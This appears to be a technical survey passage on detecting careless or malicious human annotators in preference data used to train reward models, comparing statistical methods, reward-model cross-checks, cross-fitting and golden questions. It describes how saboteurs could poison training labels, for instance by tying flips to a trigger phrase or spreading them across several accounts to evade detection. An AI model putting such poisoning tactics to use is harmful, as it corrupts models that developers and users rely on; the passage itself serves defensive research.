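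HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues grouped its labels by position, treating every first-listed label as the work of one annotator, every second-listed label as the work of another, and so on. The six positions scored between 0.479 and 0.699. They interpret this spread as a sign of real differences in annotation quality, and the positions did differ in their typical scores and margins. But each position combines labels from many people, so its score doesn't describe any individual annotator. If the order were random, all positions would have about the same quality, so the spread may reflect how Nvidia ordered the labels, or harder comparisons receiving extra labels. A person who gave 60 labels would supply at most about 0.5% of the labels in a position that covers all 11,824 pairs, so the position's score would hardly change even if that person inverted every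 label.

### Why few labels produce extreme scores

Suppose 200 honest annotators each have five overlaps, and everyone is right 75% of the time. The chance that a given annotator disagrees with colleagues on all five is 0.375⁵, or 0.7%, so one or two of the 200 will probably do so. A maximum-likelihood fit would put those annotators' accuracy at 0%.

The standard error of θ is 0.87 with five overlaps and 0.09 with 500. If an analyst ranks annotators with different numbers of labels by raw score, those with few labels will therefore fill both ends of the list. The apparent saboteurs at the bottom may be as good as the apparent experts at the top.

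Disagreeing on all five is still some evidence of malice. A full inverter does it 9.5% of the time, about 13 times as often as an honest annotator. But if only 1% of annotators are inverters, the chance that this person is one is

0.01 × 0.095/(0.01 × 0.095 + 0.99 × 0.0074) ≈ 11%.

The maximum-likelihood score ignores how rare inverters are, so it reports the worst possible accuracy for someone who is probably honest.

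### Shrinking the scores

A hierarchical prior corrects for this by treating annotators as draws from a common population. The model estimates the population's average and spread, and pulls each annotator's score towards the average, most strongly for annotators with little data.

Suppose accuracy in the population has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and roughly follows a normal curve. With independent overlaps and partners at θ = 0.5, the shrunken estimate is approximately

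(N × own estimate + 375 × average)/(N + 375),

where N is the annotator's total overlap. The prior has the same effect as giving everyone another 375 overlaps with average results. (In EM, an analyst can get a similar effect by adding about 75 imaginary labels per annotator to the M-step, three quarters of them correct.) The person who disagreed on all five comparisons now has an estimated accuracy of 73%.

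However, this prior also makes real saboteurs harder to detect. A full inverter's accuracy of 25% is ten standard deviations below the mean, so the prior gives such a person almost no probability, and it takes a lot of evidence to overcome that. An alternative is a prior with two groups, for example 99% honest annotators who are right 75% of the time and 1% full inverters. The table compares the two priors for an annotator who agrees with colleagues on exactly 37.5% of shared comparisons, the rate expected of an inverter.

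| Shared comparisons | Agreements | Estimated accuracy, normal prior | Probability of being an inverter, two-group prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3 | 74% | 3% |
| 24 | 9 | 72% | 18% |
| 40 | 15 | 70% | 63% |
| 72 | 27 | 67% | 99% |
| 200 | 75 | 58% | Over 99.9% |

After 72 overlaps, this annotator looks slightly unreliable under the normal prior but almost certainly inverted under the two-group prior. The two-group prior is clearly better for finding saboteurs, and it still doesn't flag anyone based on only a few labels.

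The model requires the analyst to assume in advance what malicious annotators do and how common they are. If the analyst assumes that 0.1% are inverters instead of 1%, the 99% in the table falls to 91%. Someone who inverts 30% of their labels agrees with colleagues 55% of the time, which is closer to the honest rate of 62.5% than to the 37.5% for someone who inverts every label. The more labels this person gives, the higher the probability the model assigns to them being honest. Adding a third group for partial inverters would help, but an honest annotator with 60% accuracy would fit that group just as well.

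The data must also be enough to estimate how much reliability varies between annotators. If 200 annotators have five overlaps each, chance alone gives their θ estimates a variance of about 0.75, while a real spread of 5 points adds only 0.01, which is too little to detect with 200 people. The analyst therefore has to estimate the spread from annotators with many labels and assume that those with few labels are similar. That assumption could easily be wrong if careless annotators tend to leave early or a manager removes them.

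*RE-PO* (2025) provides another set of scores for MultiPref's 227 annotators. It compares each label with the predictions of the language model being trained, not with other annotators' labels. Whether every annotator's reliability started at 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, most ended up close to 1 and a tail scored clearly lower. Cao, Xu and colleagues interpret this as the method finding noisy annotators.

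They call the starting value a prior, but it doesn't work like a hierarchical prior. In their main experiments, each training batch that contains an annotator's labels moves that person's score a tenth of the way towards the batch's result. After ten such batches, the starting value still has 35% of the weight, and after 50 it has less than 1%. The scores of people with few labels therefore stay near the starting value, so this method is less likely than Huang and colleagues' to give them extreme scores. For annotators with many labels, however, the score depends mostly on the last 20 or so batches, so more labels don't make it less noisy. Their histograms show that a tail persists, but not whether the same people are in it each time.

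### Do the scores improve real labels?

Bonald and Combes tested several methods on six public crowdsourcing datasets with known answers. They grouped the labels into two classes where necessary and removed workers with fewer than ten labels, because in preliminary tests no method consistently matched majority voting when those workers were included. They explain that these workers add noise and that the theory assumes many labels per worker.

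The table shows the share of items that each method mislabelled after this step. The last three columns are for Karger, Oh and Shah's message-passing algorithm, ten rounds of EM with spectral initialization, and Triangular Estimation.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Labels per annotator | Majority vote | Message passing | EM | Triangles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 39 | 108 | 24% | 28% | 28% | 18% |
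| Dog | 10 | 74 | 18% | 19% | 17% | 20% |
| Duchenne | 8 | 19 | 28% | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| RTE | 10 | 49 | 10% | 50% | 16% | 38% |
| Temp | 10 | 61 | 6% | 43% | 6% | 8% |
| Web | 6 | 88 | 14% | 2% | 6% | 3% |

Reliability scores helped a great deal on Web, where people rated how relevant web pages were to a search, but did serious harm on RTE, where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. One of Dalvi and colleagues' spectral methods mislabelled 89% of the RTE items. Reversing all its answers would have cut the error to 11%, so it had probably separated good labels from bad ones but swapped the two.

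The amount of overlap doesn't explain why results on the two datasets differed so much. Two annotators share about 2.7 items on average in RTE and about 2.4 in Web. Web's annotators gave more labels each, though, and majority voting left more room for improvement there. MultiPref's average pair overlap is also 2.4, but an analyst can't use that figure to predict whether results will resemble Web's or RTE's. A cautious analyst would compare the inferred labels with majority votes and investigate if they differ on many comparisons where the vote wasn't close.

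Removing people with fewer than ten labels may protect everyone else's scores, but it leaves those people without a score. That is acceptable if the goal is to recover labels, but a collector trying to find a saboteur has to either discard those people's labels too or accept that a saboteur could be among them.

MultiPref has no answer key, so researchers have judged reliability scores by whether they improve the models trained on the data. Huang and colleagues' method raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. When they instead dropped the comparisons on which annotators said they were least confident, without using reliability scores, the win rate was 45.2%. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, dropping those comparisons slightly lowered the raw win rate, while the full method raised it by about one percentage point.

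Part of the gain may come from identifying ambiguous comparisons rather than unreliable annotators. Huang and colleagues left ties out of training, and their model classed 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all annotators counted equally. *ResponseRank* (2025) also improved results on MultiPref, without scoring individual annotators, by training a reward model to treat a preference as stronger when more of the four annotators agreed. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. An improvement in the trained model is therefore weak evidence that the annotators' individual scores are accurate.

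### How consistent honest annotators are

Scores also depend on how much honest annotators disagree, and in real preference data they disagree often. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs, even after it excluded pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

Pan and colleagues examined where such disagreement comes from in MultiPref, where annotators rated two responses on separate criteria, such as truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as overall. Pan and colleagues selected comparisons where one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Annotators preferred that response overall 99.4% of the time when the selection was based on their own ratings of the criteria, but only 71.2% of the time when it was based on the other annotators' average ratings.

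People's overall choices thus follow almost perfectly from their own ratings, so random clicking at the last step can't explain much of the disagreement. They mostly disagree about the criteria themselves. Some may have chosen a winner first and then filled in ratings to match, which would produce the same pattern. A saboteur could also fill in matching ratings, so consistent ratings don't show that an annotator is honest.

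Annotators also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset about how harmful prompts are, 36% did. They also examined 44 large differences in PRISM where the prompt, response and model were identical, and these averaged 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, another person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

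Inattention explains some of this, but the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. Demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a collector couldn't have screened out inconsistent annotators in advance. The annotators also didn't divide neatly into reliable and unreliable groups.

These figures are for ratings of single items, and choices between two responses may be more stable. If someone's ratings of both responses drift upwards together, their choice stays the same. A choice is most likely to flip when the responses are close in quality, and honest annotators also disagree with each other in those cases.

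Inconsistent annotators can also share a bias. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Any widely shared bias lowers the reliability scores of annotators who don't share it, so a careful minority in a mostly lenient pool would score lower.

Repeated items are useful even in datasets like PRISM, where no two people judged the same responses. If an annotator judges the same comparison twice, with the responses reshuffled, a spammer who guesses will agree with their earlier choice about half the time, while a careful annotator usually will. But a full inverter, who deliberately chooses the wrong answer every time, is as consistent as an honest annotator, so you can't detect them with repeats.

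## Can a reward model stand in for the missing second label?

Outside evidence about which response is better can reveal an annotator who always reverses the correct label, which repeated comparisons can't do. A model that predicts the correct label from the text of the two responses can provide this evidence even when nobody else has labelled the comparison, because the single-label limit applies only to methods that ignore the responses' content.

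### Predictions as a second set of labels

Suppose a reward model scores the better response higher with probability p_M on every comparison, and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors. The agreement formula still applies with θ_M = 2p_M − 1, so annotator i picks the higher-scoring response with probability (1 + θ_i θ_M)/2. Every label can be compared with the model's prediction, so an annotator with r labels has r overlaps, far more than if the collector gave 10% of comparisons a second human label.

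The table is based on the earlier test for a malicious annotator, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 90% power and every honest annotator being correct 75% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Agreement with an honest annotator | Labels needed to catch a full inverter | Labels needed to catch someone who inverts 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 55% | 470 | 5,300 |
| 70% | 60% | 115 | 1,300 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 72 | 809 |
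| 80% | 65% | 48 | 550 |
| 90% | 70% | 25 | 290 |

(A developer who tests a reward model on held-out human labels measures the second column, not the first. A model that matches only 65% of fallible labels may be right 80% of the time.)

HH-RLHF's annotators gave about 1,470 labels each. With a reward model that is right 75% of the time, that is in principle enough for Anthropic to identify even annotators who inverted 30% of their labels, provided it recorded who gave each label. PRISM's annotators gave a median of 19 labels each, which would be too few even with the best model in the table.

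The reward model's predictions don't reveal anyone's absolute accuracy. Each annotator overlaps only with the model, so the overlap graph is a star, which lacks the odd cycle needed to determine absolute accuracy. If annotators match the predictions 62.5% of the time, they and the model might all be right 75% of the time, or the annotators might be right 70% of the time and the model 81%. The annotators' ranking is the same in both cases. To estimate absolute accuracy, the collector could have a second person label 500 randomly chosen comparisons. The agreement between people would give their average θ to within about 0.04.

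### Training the model on the labels it has to check

The collector usually has no finished model and has to train one on the same labels. In *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) showed how this can work with image classifiers.

Their algorithm first trains a classifier on the raw labels as if they were all correct. It then treats the classifier's predictions on the training examples as the true labels, and compares each annotator's labels with them to estimate that person's confusion matrix. From the matrices, it computes the probability that each possible label is correct. It then retrains the classifier with a loss averaged over the possible labels, weighted by these probabilities. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

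Applied to a reward model, the new loss for a vote for A from someone with estimated accuracy p would be

−p log σ(s_A − s_B) − (1 − p) log σ(s_B − s_A).

A vote with p = ½ favours neither response and only pulls their scores together. If p is below ½, the vote shifts the scores in B's favour.

The first round works only if the classifier fails to reproduce many of the wrong labels it trained on. Khetan and colleagues want it to have a small training error on correctly labelled examples and a large one on mislabelled examples. This is plausible when the correct labels follow a pattern and the errors are irregular.

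They prove a guarantee for two equally common options, assuming that the algorithm uses fresh examples in each round. Their bound on the error in each annotator's estimated accuracy has terms that shrink as the collector adds examples and labels per annotator, but it also includes 16 times the error rate of the best classifier of the chosen type, which more data does not reduce. If that classifier errs on 2% of examples, the accuracy estimates could be off by 32 percentage points under this term alone. For a reward model that errs on a quarter of comparisons, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and so rules nothing out. With 100 annotators and 95% confidence, the theorem also requires about 48,000 labels from each annotator. As with the other bounds, these constants come from the proof and are a poor guide to how the method performs.

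The theorem also addresses whether to label many examples once or fewer examples several times. Suppose the annotators are equally good, the collector can afford N labels in total, and each example gets one. The bound on the classifier's excess error is then proportional to

(1/θ²) × √(V/N),

where V measures how flexible the classifier is. Additional labels per example reduce the first factor, but they leave fewer examples to learn from. Khetan and colleagues find that one label per example gives the best bound when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. At 75%, four labels per example are best, but the bound is only 17% lower than with one.

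In the experiments, one label per image was the best use of a fixed labelling budget even when annotator quality was much lower. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, the 100 simulated annotators were either always right or guessing, and this held even when only one in five was expected to be reliable. In a separate test with one label per image, the classifier did almost as well as one trained with the true confusion matrices, so the estimated matrices must have been fairly accurate. One label per image was also the best use of the budget on ImageNet, with 1,000 simulated annotators and 1.2 million labels.

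They also used the real labels collected for MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs in which about nine people marked the objects in each image. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of objects a classifier found with the share of its detections that were right.

| Training labels | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Ordinary EM | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues' algorithm | 0.451 |
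| Final MS-COCO labels | 0.512 |

The predictions added little to ordinary EM when each image had nine labels. With a fixed budget of 35,000 labels, the new algorithm clearly beat EM when each image had few labels, and one label per image was again best.

These results are good evidence that single labels can train a good classifier. They are weaker evidence about catching saboteurs, because none of the simulated annotators did worse than guessing. CIFAR-10 is also easier to classify than preference data. The network in that experiment reached 91.5% accuracy when trained on correct labels, so its predictions could serve as a fairly good answer key.

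### Comparisons that share a response

Researchers who rank a fixed set of items have a simpler way to predict labels, because each item appears in many comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model for this purpose called Crowd-BT. Each item a has a score s_a, and annotator i prefers a to b with probability

η_i σ(s_a − s_b) + (1 − η_i) σ(s_b − s_a).

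This model mixes the Bradley-Terry model, with weight η_i, and its reversal, with weight 1 − η_i. An honest annotator has η_i = 1, a spammer ½, and an inverter 0.

With θ_i = 2η_i − 1 and t = tanh(|s_a − s_b|/2), annotator i picks the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + θ_i t)/2. This is the agreement formula with t in place of a partner's reliability. If the scores are known, a label on a pair with a gap of 1.1 (t = 0.5) provides as much evidence about the annotator as an overlap with a partner who is right 75% of the time. A gap of 0.2 (t = 0.1) provides about 4% as much.

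Shejole and colleagues' model instead multiplies the gap by the annotator's competence, β. The two models differ most on clear-cut pairs. Suppose honest annotators are right on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones. Someone with β = 0.5 would be right on 81% and 55%, while someone who judges as well as the honest annotators but inverts 30% of their own labels would be right on 68% and 54%. A weak judge and a partial saboteur can look identical under the one-coin model, but here the saboteur makes many more errors on clear pairs. This could help a collector tell them apart, although someone who clicks at random 60% of the time would look exactly like the saboteur.

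How much evidence does a shared item provide? Suppose Ava compares response 2 with response 1, and Ben compares response 2 with response 3. If the three are in random order of quality, response 2 is either the best or the worst of them two thirds of the time, so two perfect annotators would both pick it or both reject it two thirds of the time. If the one-coin model describes their errors, the probability that they treat response 2 alike is

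(1 + θ_i θ_j/3)/2.

For two honest annotators in the running example, this is 54.2%, and for an honest annotator and an inverter it is 45.8%. This gap is a third as large as the gap for a shared comparison, so the same evidence requires about nine times as many shared responses.

When items recur, the number of comparisons makes up for this weakness. Shejole and colleagues used a reading-difficulty dataset in which each of 472 passages appears in about 50 comparisons, so every label shares a passage with nearly 100 others, even if no two people judged the same pair. Crowd-BT ordered 70.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68.0% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. The gain was much smaller in their data on judging ages from faces, perhaps because the collectors had already removed annotators who failed on obvious pairs.

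### When estimating reliability makes the ranking worse

Estimating a number for each annotator can make item rankings less accurate when data are sparse. Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 annotators and 100 items, and varied the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 100,000 (4 to 200 per annotator). In one version, competences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no annotator was malicious. Crowd-BT and two methods based on competence ranked the items less accurately than plain Bradley-Terry when there were few comparisons, but more accurately when there were many.

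In the other version, competences ranged from −1 to 1, so about half the annotators were malicious. Plain Bradley-Terry then did badly however many comparisons it had, while the methods that estimate competence did well even with few. Crowd-BT was the least robust of these when annotators had fewer than about eight comparisons each. (Such a balanced pool has no honest majority to show which end of the ranking is the top, so these scores presumably rely on some other way of choosing the direction.)

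Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that modelling differences between annotators gives strictly more precise scores than ignoring them. Their proof applies as the data grow without limit while the number of annotators stays fixed, so it doesn't contradict the simulation without malicious annotators. With four comparisons per person, the competence estimates are mostly noise, which they add to the ranking. A collector with sparse data might therefore train the reward model with equal weights unless there is some sign of malice, and use the reliability scores only to look for possible malicious annotators.

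Even with 2,000 comparisons, each item in these simulations still appeared about 40 times, which gave the methods an advantage that preference data don't offer. When the researchers raised the number of items from 50 to 2,500, every method did worse.

### When most responses appear only once

In a typical preference dataset, each prompt has its own pair of responses, and neither appears again. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) notes how sparse these comparisons are and analyses reward models that compute scores from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text). Such a model can link comparisons that share no response. If honest annotators tend to prefer code that runs, for example, the model can learn this from thousands of prompts and predict the better response to a prompt that only one person has judged.

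How well these links work depends on whether the model can learn quality from the embeddings. If two responses differ in a way the embeddings don't capture, their scores will be about the same, and we will learn almost nothing about the annotator from the label. If the embeddings capture length better than accuracy, the model will measure whether annotators like long answers.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural reward model together with a trust value for each annotator. It uses the same formula as Shejole and colleagues, but a network computes the scores, and no two annotators label the same pair. The simulated annotators compare recordings of a robot's movements. The trust values rise for annotators whose labels match the reward model, move towards zero for spammers and become negative for inverters, whose labels the method then reverses.

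As with agreement rates, reversing every trust value and every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two solutions by starting with all rewards at zero and all trust values equal. The first training step then weights everyone equally, so the larger group of annotators determines the direction of the rewards.

The test used 500 simulated recordings, each described by 16 features at every step, and 256 labels per annotator. With three honest annotators and one inverter, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. When the starting rewards were large and random, this fell to 36% of runs, because the early trust values followed the random rewards. With one honest annotator and three inverters, the method always chose the wrong direction. In pools of ten annotators, it found the right direction in about 99% of runs whenever honest annotators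 outnumbered malicious ones.

Cao and colleagues warn of a similar danger for language models, because a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to incorrect labels. They prove that their updates recover the true reliabilities, but only under idealised assumptions and with unlimited data.

Negative trust helped in the robot experiments. In one task where one of four annotators inverted every label, the trained robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with near zero under equal weighting. In another task, replacing a spammer with an inverter improved the robot's performance in most matched tests when feedback was scarce. This fits the earlier result that inverters count as informative and spammers don't.

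Partial attackers, who inverted a random quarter or half of their labels, were harder to recognise because their trust values ended near zero or slightly positive, as those of weak but honest annotators would.

The theory doesn't explain why private sets of pairs were enough. Hosseini and colleagues prove that rewards and trust values are identifiable up to scale and direction if annotators are connected through shared comparisons, but their experiments had none. They describe the shared network as an optimisation mechanism, not an identifiability result. Private sets were probably enough in the simulation because the reward had only 16 unknown weights. With 256 labels from each annotator, one person's labels were almost enough to estimate those weights up to scale, and an inverter's weights would come out reversed. A reward model for text has a far larger space of possible preferences to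 learn, and many annotators give fewer than 256 labels.

### Weighting comparisons instead of people

Another approach ignores who gave each label and asks which labels look wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. If the Bradley-Terry model gives the reported preference probability p, the label has probability

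wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

If all of one annotator's comparisons had to share the same w, this would be Crowd-BT.

The method first trains the language model with ordinary DPO. It then looks for labels where the model's implied score for the rejected response is well above its score for the preferred one, relative to the typical gap between its scores for two responses. It lowers the weights of these labels, possibly to 0, which reverses them, and keeps all other weights at exactly 1. Training then continues with the new weights.

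One label reveals little about itself, however good the model is. Luo and colleagues prove that, even with the true margin d known, the best test of whether somebody flipped a label is wrong with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|)

if flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely. Where an unflipped label would be right 75% of the time, the test is wrong 25% of the time. Their guarantee for finding every flip requires margins slightly above ln m on all m comparisons. With 20,000 comparisons, that is a margin of about 9.9, at which honest annotators would make one mistake in 20,000 labels.

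In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. With ordinary DPO, its win rate against a model trained on the original labels fell from 45.9% when 10% of the labels were flipped to 34.5% when 30% were. With weighted DPO, the win rate stayed between 53% and 55%. A competing method that spread its corrections almost evenly did equally well, so a good final model doesn't show that a method found the bad labels. The weighted method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others, and at most half of the labels it flagged had been flipped.

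Flags this poor could still identify a person if the collector counted them by annotator. If 30% of the labels from someone who inverts every label are flagged, compared with 12% for honest annotators, the earlier test needs about 80 labels to tell them apart. That is nearly as many as with a human partner who is right 75% of the time. For someone who inverts 30% of their labels, the test needs about 760. Both estimates assume that flags on one person's labels are independent and that the detection rate stays the same when one person is responsible for many of the flips. Luo and colleagues spread their flips at random, so they didn't test this.

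Flips that depend on the content are much harder to correct. In another simulation, Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as an attacker might tie them to a trigger phrase. The angle between the estimated and true directions of preference was 34 degrees with DPO and 32 degrees with the weights, compared with 9 degrees when the method had the correct labels. The model had learned part of the pattern behind the flips, so its predictions no longer contradicted many of the flipped labels.

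### When annotators shape the reference

Annotators whose labels help train the model can shift the standard the collector uses to judge them. The simplest way is through memorisation. Suppose the model reproduces 40% of its training labels, right or wrong, and behaves like a model with 75% accuracy on the rest. Honest annotators then match it on 77.5% of comparisons and inverters on 62.5%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, and it would disappear if the model memorised every label, because every annotator would then match it perfectly.

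A prolific annotator can do more damage. Suppose one inverter supplies 60% of the labels on poetry prompts and everyone else is honest. Only 45% of the poetry labels then favour the better poem, so a model that learns the majority preference for poetry will favour the worse one. The inverter agrees with the model on 75% of poetry comparisons, while the honest annotators agree with it on 25%. Random assignment prevents this in a large pool because nobody gets more than a small share of any topic. But when annotators write their own prompts, an attacker could easily supply most of the comparisons that contain a particular trigger phrase.

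Coordinated annotators can do the same even if none of them labels unusually many pairs. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, study malicious voters who may collude and know everyone else's votes. If these voters make up a constant fraction of the pool and always vote for the worse item, a standard ranking algorithm can return scores that stay far from the truth however many votes it gets. The researchers prove that no algorithm can guarantee good scores once half the voters are malicious, and their own algorithm tolerates any smaller fraction. But it finds suspicious voters by comparing many people's votes on the same pairs, and a dataset with single labels has only one vote per pair.

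The model's mistakes can also look like an annotator's mistakes. Suppose the model is right on 80% of comparisons overall but only 60% of those about code. An honest annotator who labels only code and is right 75% of the time will match it 55% of the time. A collector who assumes the model is 80% accurate everywhere would conclude that this annotator is right only 58% of the time. An equally accurate annotator who deliberately inverts 30% of their labels on ordinary prompts would match the model 56% of the time, and so would look slightly more reliable than the honest one. More labels would only make the collector more confident in the wrong conclusion. It is therefore safer to compare annotators who work on similar prompts.

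Differences in taste cause the same problem, since using one reward model assumes there is one correct ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that pairwise preferences alone can't identify different types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

### Scoring each annotator with a model trained on the others

Cross-fitting removes an annotator's influence on their own score. The collector divides the annotators into, say, ten groups and trains ten reward models, each on the labels from nine groups. Each model scores only the annotators whose labels it wasn't trained on. This requires ten training runs, but the models can be smaller than the developer's final model.

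The fresh examples in Khetan and colleagues' proof serve a similar purpose, since the classifier can't have memorised labels it never saw. But if the collector holds out only random comparisons, the model can still learn a saboteur's pattern from the rest of their labels, so the collector has to hold out every comparison the saboteur labelled.

In the poetry example, holding out the inverter leaves only honest labels on poetry, so the model learns to favour the better poem and the inverter's agreement rate falls from 75% to 25%. However, the models that score the honest annotators are still trained on the inverter's labels. They still favour the worse poem, so honest annotators still match them only 25% of the time. Cross-fitting therefore corrects only the inverter's score. To protect the honest annotators, the collector also needs to limit how much weight one person's labels carry on any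 topic.

Neither step is enough if the attacker uses several accounts. Suppose four accounts in different groups each supply 15% of the poetry labels. When the collector holds out one of them, the other three still supply 53% of the remaining labels, so the model still favours the worse poem and the held-out account scores well. If the attacker used two accounts at 30% each, the other account would supply 43% of the remaining labels, and cross-fitting would expose both. Collectors should therefore put accounts that might be linked, such as those from one contractor or one device, in the same group. Cross-fitting also does not help with a bias that most annotators share, because every model will learn it from the other groups.

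Holding people out can also hurt honest specialists. If someone is the only annotator who works on Finnish legal questions, the model that scores them has seen no such labels. Its predictions may be close to chance, and the specialist will match them about half the time, as a spammer would. Weighting each label by the size of the predicted gap reduces this problem. If L is +1 when the annotator picks the higher-scoring response and −1 otherwise, and t is again tanh(|gap|/2), the estimate is

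θ_i ≈ Σ t L / Σ t²,

summed over the annotator's comparisons. Labels on pairs that the model can't separate then count for little, and someone with only such pairs gets a wide margin of error instead of a low score. But this works only if the gaps are calibrated, meaning that honest annotators pick the higher-scoring response about as often as the gap implies. If the model is confidently wrong about Finnish law, the specialist will still look malicious.

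## Where should extra labels go to make a malicious annotator detectable?

A collector who doesn't trust a reward model to judge annotators can pay for more labels instead. The same number of extra labels can be very useful for detecting a malicious annotator or almost useless, depending on which questions are labeled and who labels them.

### Questions with known answers

Checking an annotator against a known correct label, instead of a colleague's label, keeps the colleague's mistakes from affecting the result. This doubles the gap in agreement rate between an honest annotator and a full inverter to 50 percentage points. The table shows results for the earlier test, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% power, on ordinary comparisons and on clear ones that honest annotators get right 95% of the time.

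| Annotator | Ordinary questions needed | Clear questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always inverts | 15 | 4 |
| Spammer | 63 | 14 |
| Inverts 30% | 172 | About 30 |
| Inverts 10% | 1,480 | About 190 |

(The first column uses the same normal approximation as before. An exact calculation raises the 15 to 19.)

The test needs about a fifth as many ordinary known-answer questions as peer overlaps. However, a second label on an existing comparison creates an overlap for both people who labelled it. Known-answer questions are therefore about two and a half times as informative per label paid for, rather than five times, but they add nothing to the training data.

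A preference question has a known answer only if something other than taste settles it. One response might contain a factual error or code that doesn't run, or the instructions might name a narrow criterion. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* uses a prompt asking how to make an ex feel bad on social media. One response advises against it and the other explains how, so an annotator told to pick the safer response has an easy choice. The same paper contrasts this with two competent short histories of the bed, neither of which is clearly better.

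Which labels to check annotators against also depends on why the developer is asking them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), choosing between the designers' own labels and other annotators' labels requires a principled basis. If annotators are supposed to apply the developer's rules, the developer's answer is the right one, but if they are supposed to speak for the public, disagreeing with the developer isn't an error.

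*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* suggests finding candidate golden questions cheaply by taking the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain and having experts check them. In most of the six datasets the paper examined, the model matched the recorded preference on over 90% of the comparisons in its most certain tenth. The expert check matters because a reward model can be confident about a bias it learned from the majority.

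The same researchers tested such questions on 90 people recruited online. Each person judged nine comparisons, two of which decided a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, those two looked like the rest. For the other 45, those two prompts included an instruction to pick a particular response, like a survey's attention check. The table shows accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one |
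| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary-looking question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at separating good annotators from bad ones. This is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only 4 points, and with seven answers per person, that difference has a standard error of at least 5 points. All nine comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the checks predict accuracy on difficult comparisons.

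Collectors can also have an expert grade a random sample of someone's existing labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The annotator then agrees with the expert with probability

(1 + cη)/2,

where c measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. If each picks the more popular response 75% of the time, c is 0.25 and the expert is no more useful than an honest colleague. On three of four preference datasets, they found that reliably telling fully careful annotators from less careful ones would take 100 to 500 graded labels per person, even for a test that knew how popular each response was. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear.

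Both papers also consider annotators who adjust their effort to the checks. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, k. But annotators who expect an accurate test can save effort by staying just above the pass mark, where the verdict remains uncertain, and the uncertainty then shrinks only as 1/√(k log k). Liu, Wang and colleagues find the same rate for the company's loss compared with observing effort directly, and show that pay proportional to the score reduces the loss to order 1/k, the best possible rate. These results are about lazy annotators. A saboteur who doesn't care about the bonus has no reason to stay near the pass mark, so the sample sizes in the first table still apply.

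Fewer known-answer questions are enough if the goal is only to recover correct answers. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) studies people who estimate quantities such as prices. If the collector measures each person's bias from the known-answer questions alone, the best number is about √r of each person's r answers, or roughly 10 out of 100. If the collector estimates biases and answers together, about r/√m is enough, or one question when r is 100 and m is 10,000. Judging one person still takes 15 or more, because other people's answers don't make up for a lack of evidence about that person.

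All of these checks work only if annotators can't recognise them.

### Choosing who gives the second label

Second labels don't require an answer key, but a careless assignment can waste them. Suppose each of 100 annotators labels a batch, and the collector passes it to the next person on an alphabetical list. The overlap graph is then a ring of 100 people, which is an even cycle. By the odd-cycle condition of Ma and colleagues, the sizes of the reliabilities stay undetermined however large the batches are. They also stay undetermined if the day shift always labels first and the night shift always labels second. Permanent partners are worse, because they split the pool into 50 separate pairs.

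Assigning comparisons one at a time, at random, avoids these patterns. Karger and colleagues give each comparison one slot per label it needs and each annotator one slot per label they will give, then match the slots at random. With 100 annotators and two labels on each of 10,000 comparisons, the same person will get a comparison twice about 100 times. The collector can redraw those assignments or keep them as consistency checks.

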